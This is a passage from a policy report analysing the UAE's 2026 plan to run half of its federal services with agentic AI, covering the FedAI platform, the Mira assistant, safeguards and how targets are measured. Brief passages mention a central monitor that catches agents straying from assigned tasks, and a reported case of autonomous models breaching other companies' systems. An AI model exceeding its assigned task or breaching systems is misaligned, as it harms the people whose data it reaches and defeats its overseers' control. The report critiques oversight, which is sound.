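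The Cabinet approved a full strategy for the project on 25 November, seven months after setting the target. It repeats the goals of 50% and 80,000 employees and adds three more, as Gulf News reported. The government wants to halve the time needed to carry out operations and develop strategies, to improve the quality and accuracy of its output by 90%, and to run at least 90% of its agentic AI systems on secure government infrastructure. (How anyone could check such percentages is a question for the next section.)

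The main target also became softer. In April the government planned to adopt autonomous models, but the November strategy refers to models "supported by" agentic AI. Under the later wording, a process in which an official decides and an agent does the paperwork could count towards the 50%, which would make the target easier to reach and probably safer.

The deadline has also become looser. The two years originally announced end in April 2028, but the government's website now gives only the year 2028, and in October 2026 Al Olama was still speaking of the next two years.

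### FedAI and its suppliers

FedAI is the shared platform on which federal entities are to build, obtain and run their agents. The Cabinet approved it together with the strategy. Its "National AI Gateway" gives entities a single secure point of access. Entities can also share useful agents they have built, so if the labour ministry has a good agent for checking documents, for example, the health ministry shouldn't need to pay for another.

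On 27 November Sheikh Hamdan announced the first 17 partners, which will supply models, platforms and other technology, according to *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026). *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) lists Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Google Cloud and the local company Arabic.AI among them. The government also announced nine training partners (Ata, 2026, *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*). Four are from the UAE (Etisalat, Inception42, Presight and ai71) and five are foreign (Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle, Amazon Web Services and Accenture).

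In July, Inception42, a unit of the Abu Dhabi AI group G42, was already planning to deploy agents across the federal government that quarter, according to Circuit's *Abu Dhabi's Inception42 installs AI agents across UAE government*. So at least one supplier was at work months before the Cabinet approved the common platform.

### A request through Mira

Most people would use the new system through an assistant called Mira. From March 2027, everyone who uses federal services is supposed to be able to ask Mira for what they need in their own language and words. The Cabinet has told all federal entities to connect their services to Mira by set dates.

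Housing support for citizens is a useful example because the decision matters a great deal to the applicant. The federal Sheikh Zayed Housing Programme has made more than 75,000 such decisions since 1999, worth over AED 54 billion. The general description in the UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026) suggests how an application might go:

1. The applicant tells Mira that she needs help with a house. She would probably sign in with UAE Pass, the national digital identity, which the government's existing assistant already uses, according to the UAE Government's *U-Ask*.
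2. Mira identifies the right service and gathers what the government already knows about her. Under the data-sharing policy of April 2026, other entities should supply their records so that she doesn't have to submit them again.
3. Mira completes and submits the application, as far as its authorisation allows.
4. The housing programme assesses the case. An agent could check the documents and recommend an outcome, and an official would then approve or refuse.
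5. Mira gives her the answer and follows up, for instance by asking for a missing document. She can get human support "when needed".

The fourth step is the uncertain one. Officials are to keep their judgment over consequential matters, according to The Week's *Human-centric AI* (2026), and a refusal of housing support surely qualifies. But the government's page describes systems that "make decisions", and its announcements do not list the decisions that only a person may take. An agent might reasonably approve a straightforward application by itself, but a mistaken refusal may leave the applicant without a home she was entitled to.

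Suppose the housing programme refuses her because another entity's record of her income is out of date. Each minister or entity head is responsible for the project in their own organisation, so the programme should have to answer for the refusal. But the other entity kept the outdated record, Mira fetched it, and a private company may have built the agent that relied on it. The government hasn't announced a rule for dividing responsibility among them. Human support might help the applicant find the error, but she would need a right of appeal to have the decision changed, and the announcements about Mira and FedAI don't include one.

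It also matters whether she can apply in another way. Mira is to be the "unified and exclusive" platform for federal services, according to the headline of Sky News Arabia's *"ميره" وFedAI* (2026). A single assistant that works in many languages would be an improvement in a country where most residents are foreign. But if Mira is the only platform, someone whose request it misinterprets may have no other way to apply.

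### The "control tower" and other safeguards

The most specific safeguard so far is a central monitoring system that Al Olama calls a "control tower". He told a panel in Dubai in October 2026 that it records what agents across the federal government do and how they reach decisions. AI systems and employees continuously audit the records to catch agents that stray from their assigned tasks. Emarat Al Youm published his account in *عمر العلماء: تقديم 50% من الخدمات الحكومية بالذكاء الاصطناعي خلال عامين* (2026). On the same panel, he called for an international agreement to stop autonomous systems from deciding to kill people or launch weapons.

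In June, experts had warned that the government needed to turn its governance policies into working controls, according to Computer Weekly's *UAE's push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* (2026). A monitoring system is one such control. In the housing case, a good log would show which income record the agent used and whether an official looked at it before refusing. Estonia has a related plan to give each AI agent a digital identity so that the state can track its decisions, according to Aldane's *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities* (2026).

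How much the control tower protects people depends on details that Al Olama didn't give. An audit after a decision won't help the applicant unless someone can reverse the decision. If agents handled half of the government's work, human auditors could read only a small share of the logs, so other AI systems would do most of the checking, and they might miss the same errors the agents do. The monitoring is also internal, and Al Olama didn't mention an outside auditor or a way for residents to see the records of their own cases.

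The other safeguards are more conventional. Under a design guide for government services, entities are to protect privacy and limit agents to authorised actions. In November the Cabinet added a section on buying AI to the government's financial rules. It also approved a framework for managing cyber crises and a "zero trust" policy, under which a network checks every user and device each time instead of trusting those already inside.

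### The argument over speed

Al Olama's case for moving fast is mostly about competition. He argued at the May retreat that early adopters of agentic AI would lead the world's rankings for governance and competitiveness, while slower governments would fall further behind. A year earlier, he had used the example of Britain's Locomotive Act, a nineteenth-century law that held cars to walking pace by making someone walk in front of each vehicle with a red flag (Alomar, 2025, *UAE to evaluate government departments on AI use, minister says*). An editorial in The National (2026) supported a rollout across the whole government over one limited to a few departments.

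ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, provided the best practical evidence that a large state organisation can adopt agents quickly for office work. Its chief executive, Sultan Al Jaber, who is also the federal industry minister, told the retreat that the company had more than 115 agents in functions such as finance, procurement and auditing, and that it had trained 20,000 employees to build their own. The example is less helpful on public services, because ADNOC's agents don't decide who gets a visa or a house, and residents who distrust the government's agents can't apply for a visa elsewhere.

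Al Gergawi has responded to worries about staff by saying that agentic AI "does not replace people" but makes them more capable. That may be true of the first four agents, but it's harder to reconcile with the plan's stated benefits, which include lower operating costs, unless the savings come from somewhere other than salaries.

The way the government assesses its ministers is a more serious problem. The April announcement included rewards for ministers who adopt agents quickly, but no matching penalty if those agents make bad decisions. A minister who delays a launch to test for errors could therefore look worse than one who launches on time and fixes the errors later. The government could correct this fairly easily, for example by counting a service towards the 50% target only once its error rate is no higher than it was under human staff.

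Another good option is a middle course in which agents identify cases, gather evidence and recommend action, while people make any decision with serious consequences. The Week, an Indian magazine, suggested this for India, giving the example of a system that wrongly cancels a benefit or denies a pension. The UAE's first agents already work roughly this way, so the government would only have to keep the rule as it extends the use of agents to public services. It would lose some of the promised speed, because officials need time to read each case properly for their approval to be a real check.

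Security becomes harder as agents gain access to more systems. *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (Scarcella and Merken, 2026) reported in August that major AI developers had disclosed cases of their autonomous models breaching other companies' systems. A government agent with access to tax, health and identity records could do a lot of damage in the same way, either through its own error or because an attacker had taken control of it. FedAI's single gateway makes agents easier to watch and shut off, but a failure there could affect many ministries at once.

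The government describes FedAI as "sovereign", yet several of its best-known partners are American. Running their models on government infrastructure should keep the data under UAE control, but a supplier could still raise prices or withdraw a model, and a foreign government could restrict what the supplier may sell. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* (2026) raises a related concern about governments in general, that public services could become private "black boxes". The shared platform gives the UAE some protection if ministries can switch models without rebuilding their agents, which is more realistic with 17 partners than with one. How much protection it gives depends on whether a ministry can replace a foreign model at short notice and keep its services running.

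## How progress is measured and reported

The best-known number in the 2031 strategy is AED 335 billion, the extra output the government thought AI could bring to the UAE. Officials can't use this number to measure progress, even though it looks like a target.

### The AED 335 billion estimate

The UAE Government calculated the figure from the national accounts, which record output by industry, and a review of what AI could do in each industry around 2018. It assumed every industry would automate as far as that technology allowed, and added up the gains.

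| Industry | Estimated gain (AED billion) |
|---|---|
| Finance, professional and other services | 103 |
| Resources and mining | 86 |
| Construction | 39 |
| Retail trade | 33 |
| Logistics | 19 |
| Utilities | 5 |
| Manufacturing, hospitality, information technology, agriculture, and government and social services together | 50 |
| Total | 335 |

The government equated the total to a 26% rise in output, which implies a starting point of about AED 1,290 billion. The AED 136 billion in the case for tourism probably came from adding the table's gains in finance and other services to those in retail trade, since they sum to that amount. The government's chart listed hospitality separately, at AED 18 billion at most.

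The strategy also cites an estimate by the consulting firm PwC that AI would contribute AED 353 billion to GDP by 2030, or 13.6% of the total. This figure is similar to the government's own estimate but doesn't confirm it. PwC projected yearly productivity growth forward, and its percentage implies a GDP of about AED 2,600 billion in 2030, twice the base of the government's estimate. The government admitted that the similarity was almost a coincidence.

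Neither figure works as a yearly measure. The AED 335 billion figure is a ceiling with no date. Repeating the calculation with the AI of 2026, which can do far more office work, would raise the ceiling even if no company had changed anything. PwC's figure is for 2030, but checking it then would require an estimate of how large the economy would have been without AI. National accounts don't show how much of an industry's output came from software, and a change in the oil price could easily hide the effect.

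The strategy also cites a forecast that the Middle East and Africa together would spend about AED 420 million a year on AI by 2021. The possible gain estimated for the UAE alone was about 800 times as large.

### Promises that can be checked

A few commitments in the 2031 strategy were specific enough to check. "Unclear" in the table means that the main Cabinet announcements on AI in April, May and November 2026 give no result.

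| Promise | Evidence that would settle it | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Extra AI training for a third of science and technology graduates, about 2,000 a year | A yearly count of graduates trained | Unclear |
| AI training for all senior officials | The share who have finished a course | Courses are running, but the share is unclear |
| UAI seal for good AI companies | Published criteria and a list of holders | Unclear |
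| National Virtual AI Institute | A founding decision and a list of partners | Unclear |
| Digital library of AI research in English and Arabic | A public catalogue | Partial: the AI and Blockchain Council lists a library of Emirati AI code, which is not the same thing |
| More open data than the 537 datasets then available | A new count on the same definition | Unclear; open data was still on the ministerial agenda in July 2026 |

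Progress on the promise to give graduates extra training should be simple to report. At 2,000 graduates a year from 2019, about 16,000 would have had the training by the end of 2026.

The promise about senior officials should be even easier to measure. Training has continued, with a government AI programme graduating its sixth cohort at the May 2026 retreat, according to Dubai Media Office. The group is also small enough to count. The UAE Government reported Sheikh Mohammed as saying that the 1,000 most important federal officials were present when the Cabinet approved Mira in November. The Prime Minister's Office could probably work out the percentage trained quickly.

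Open data is harder to judge by counting datasets. A ministry can raise its count by splitting one yearly table into twelve monthly files, and a developer may get more from one large, clean dataset than from a hundred small ones. In July, the Ministerial Council for AI and Development considered recommendations from the Federal National Council on statistics and open data, according to the UAE Government. The Federal National Council, a consultative assembly, seems to have thought more work was needed.

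The 2031 strategy also contains several baselines that the government never turned into targets. Full-time researchers made up 0.19% of the population, compared with 0.66% in Singapore. About 40% of the workforce had good digital skills, and 0.2% were AI experts. The country ranked 35th for investment in research and development. Officials could update these figures every year or two, and they would be better measures of talent and research than an estimate of GDP.

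The UAE government noted with approval that Singapore had backed its "Smart Nation" brand, the model for UAI, with regular indicators of progress, but it set out no such indicators in its own strategy.

### How the government reports

Most official reporting on AI consists of press statements issued after meetings. The Ministerial Council for AI and Development reviewed the Agentic AI Project's stages, tracks and targets in July 2026, but the published account has no figures. Middle East AI News's account of the September review also omits the number of services that federal entities had surveyed.

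When officials do give numbers, they tend to count activities. The AI and Blockchain Council discussed 60 initiatives in the second phase of the 2031 strategy, according to Unlock Blockchain. That figure gives an idea of how busy the council was, but not of how many initiatives were finished or whether anyone benefited. An initiative could also be anything from a training day to a national data platform.

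The government reports on other policies in more detail. At the May 2026 meeting that approved the framework for agentic AI, the Cabinet also reviewed its electric vehicle policy, and Dubai Media Office reported that the number of public charging stations had risen from 360 in 2021 to 1,200 in 2025. The Cabinet also reviewed the results of an industrial technology programme that had assessed more than 620 companies and has its own index. In November, when the Cabinet approved the agentic AI strategy, it heard that foreign direct investment had reached AED 177 billion in 2025.

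The Cabinet's statement in May gave no information on whether a third of graduates now get AI training or what happened to the pilot projects in tourism, even though the 2031 strategy had been in force for seven years. The agentic AI programme was harder to report on, because good government decisions are harder to count than charging stations and the programme was only a few weeks old.

The clearest evidence on formal evaluation is an entry in the OECD's database. *UAE National Strategy for AI* lists "No" both for whether the strategy has been evaluated and for whether results are public. An OECD analyst last updated the entry in December 2025. It isn't wholly reliable, since its answer on coordination between governments describes an international AI panel that the UAE only hoped to help create. But the UAE's own contact point submitted the entry and would have had good reason to mention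 a favourable evaluation. The main Cabinet announcements of 2026 don't mention a full progress report or an independent audit either.

Inside the government, the Cabinet reviews yearly reports from federal councils, and Sheikh Mansour's council has examined the Agentic AI Project at least twice. Ministers may well have figures that the public hasn't seen. But a ministry can explain poor results privately, and outsiders can't compare one year with the next.

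### The digital economy target

The UAE's target for the digital economy, which is to grow from 9.7% of GDP in 2022 to 19.4% in 2032, is better defined than anything in the 2031 strategy. If the share rises by the same amount each year, it should reach about 14% in 2026, so a current official figure would show whether the country is on course.

Any such figure needs care because the government set the target before settling how to measure the sector. Dubai Media Office said in 2022 that the new strategy would define the digital economy and create a single way to measure its growth. If the new definition included all online retail, for example, the sector's share could jump without any change in the economy. A fair comparison would require recalculating the 9.7% under the new definition.

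The digital economy's reported share also depends on which measure of GDP is used. The 2022 announcement put it at 9.7% of total GDP but 11.7% of non-oil GDP. Comparing a new non-oil figure with the old total-GDP figure would therefore show a gain of two percentage points even if neither share had changed. A rise in the oil price lowers the digital share of total GDP by increasing total GDP.

Because the digital economy target is a share of GDP, it also gets harder to meet if the rest of the economy does well. The government wants GDP to reach AED 3 trillion by 2031, and 19.4% of that would be about AED 580 billion. Reaching that figure would be weak evidence that AI policy had worked, because the digital economy also includes a lot of ordinary telecoms and software.

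### What international rankings can show

Officials often use international comparisons instead. Citing Microsoft's latest report, Al Gergawi told the May 2026 retreat that the UAE led the world in AI adoption, with a rate above 70%. He said that none of this would have been possible without nine years of strategies, legislation and investment, according to Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026).

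The UAE's AI adoption rate, Microsoft's estimate of how many working-age people use AI tools, is an achievement for the country but weak evidence that the strategy worked. The UAE has a young, well-connected workforce and many office jobs, and many residents work in a second language, which makes chatbots especially useful. People there would probably have taken up AI quickly under almost any government. Free courses and official enthusiasm may have helped, but measuring how much would require comparing the UAE with similar rich, urban countries that did less.

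Al Gergawi also called the UAE's government, society and financial sector the most "AI-mature" in the world. The Microsoft figure measures national adoption, so it can't support the claim about government. A resident who uses a chatbot to write a job application adds to that figure whether or not the labour ministry has any working AI agents.

Other well-known indexes have different problems. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, rates how ready governments are to use AI, but a country can gain points for having a national strategy, so a higher score may reflect the strategy's existence rather than its results. Stanford University's comparison of national AI strength draws on factors such as research, investment and talent, so the UAE's score would partly reflect Abu Dhabi's universities and state-owned companies. The United Nations e-government survey, which covers online services, telecoms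 and education, is the closest of these to the federal government's own work, but a country can do well in it by having good websites, without using AI.

Rankings are more useful for finding weaknesses. If the UAE scored well on online services but poorly on open data, for instance, ministers would know to look at open data.

### Testing the targets of 2026

The Agentic AI Project has more numerical targets than the 2031 strategy, and its targets changed within six months. The table compares Al Gergawi's targets at the May retreat with those of the November strategy, as Gokulan reported them.

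| Subject | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 50% of services and 50% of operations moved to agentic AI | 50% of sectors, services and processes |
| Speed | Complex decisions ten times faster | At least 50% less time for operations and for developing strategies |
| Quality | Decisions 100% more accurate and better | Outputs 90% better in quality and accuracy |
| Staff | 80,000 trained, with the capacity of 800,000 | 80,000 trained |

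The November speed targets, which call for halving the time a task takes, are more believable than the May target, which implied cutting it by 90%. They cover different kinds of work, so the government may not have formally dropped the May target.

The staffing target from May doesn't fit the evidence Al Gergawi gave for it. He said global studies show that AI can raise productivity by more than 40% in some sectors. A 40% gain would give 80,000 employees the capacity of 112,000, but reaching 800,000 would require each employee to do the work of ten.

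What the 50% coverage target requires depends on whether officials count services or transactions. Half of the federal government's 1,633 digital services would be about 817. A ministry could reach its share by converting rarely used services and leaving the busiest ones unchanged. If officials counted transactions, converting a few popular services, such as visa renewals, might be enough to meet the target. Counting transactions would be better because it reflects what residents use, though it could leave people with unusual cases waiting for years.

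Counting agents wouldn't help either. At the May retreat, the government launched what it called its first four AI agents, while Al Gergawi said in his speech there that his own ministry was already running around 140 agentic AI assistants on the GovAI platform. Both statements can be true if an "agent" is a finished system for the whole government and an "assistant" is a small tool for one team, but a target that mixed the two would mean very little. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court have higher goals, but without a shared definition, their 75% could involve less change than another ministry's 50%.

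Time is easier to measure, but the target could refer to either the official's time or the applicant's. An application for housing support might take an official two hours of work and the applicant two weeks of waiting. An AI agent that halved the official's work would meet the target if only the official's time counts, but it would barely help the applicant.

Some of the time saved may also come from simpler procedures rather than from AI. Dubai Media Office reported that, on the day it announced the 50% target, the Cabinet adopted a code for government services and "Zero Bureaucracy" that aims to simplify procedures. If a ministry drops an unnecessary form and then adds an agent, dropping the form may account for most of the time saved. Residents would still benefit, but agentic AI would look more effective than it is.

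The quality target, a 90% rise in accuracy, has the most serious problem. A service that decides 10,000 cases a year and gets 9,000 right would have to get 17,100 right, which is impossible. No service that is already right more than about 53% of the time could improve that much. Applied to decisions, the target makes sense only as a cut in mistakes, from 1,000 to 100 in this example. On that reading, the May target of 100% would have meant no mistakes at all. The government could also mean a score from inspections or customer surveys, but a satisfied applicant hasn't necessarily had a correct decision.

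All of these targets need a baseline from before the agents were introduced. The government set the 50% target before working out how to reach it, and Dubai Protocol describes Al Gergawi's team as still identifying the requirements and mechanisms. The first-phase survey of services could have supplied a baseline if federal entities recorded how long each service took and how often it went wrong before they launched their agents, since old error rates are hard to reconstruct later.

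Under the May framework, the team led by each minister or entity head sets its own targets and indicators. This is partly reasonable, since a good result in tax auditing differs from a good result in a clinic. But the government also assesses ministers on how quickly they adopt agentic AI, and it plans to link staff training to promotions, so the people who choose the indicators have a personal interest in choosing easy ones.

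The Cabinet could reduce the temptation and keep the flexibility by setting a few common definitions and letting each ministry add its own. The common definitions could cover, for example, what makes a service "converted" and when an application's processing time begins. The AI and Data Authority is the obvious body to write them because it sets federal AI standards, but it is less suited to checking the results because its chairman, Al Olama, also leads the project's work on technology and data. State auditors with no part in the project could take a random sample of cases from each service, before and after the change, and publish how long the cases took and how many were handled wrongly.
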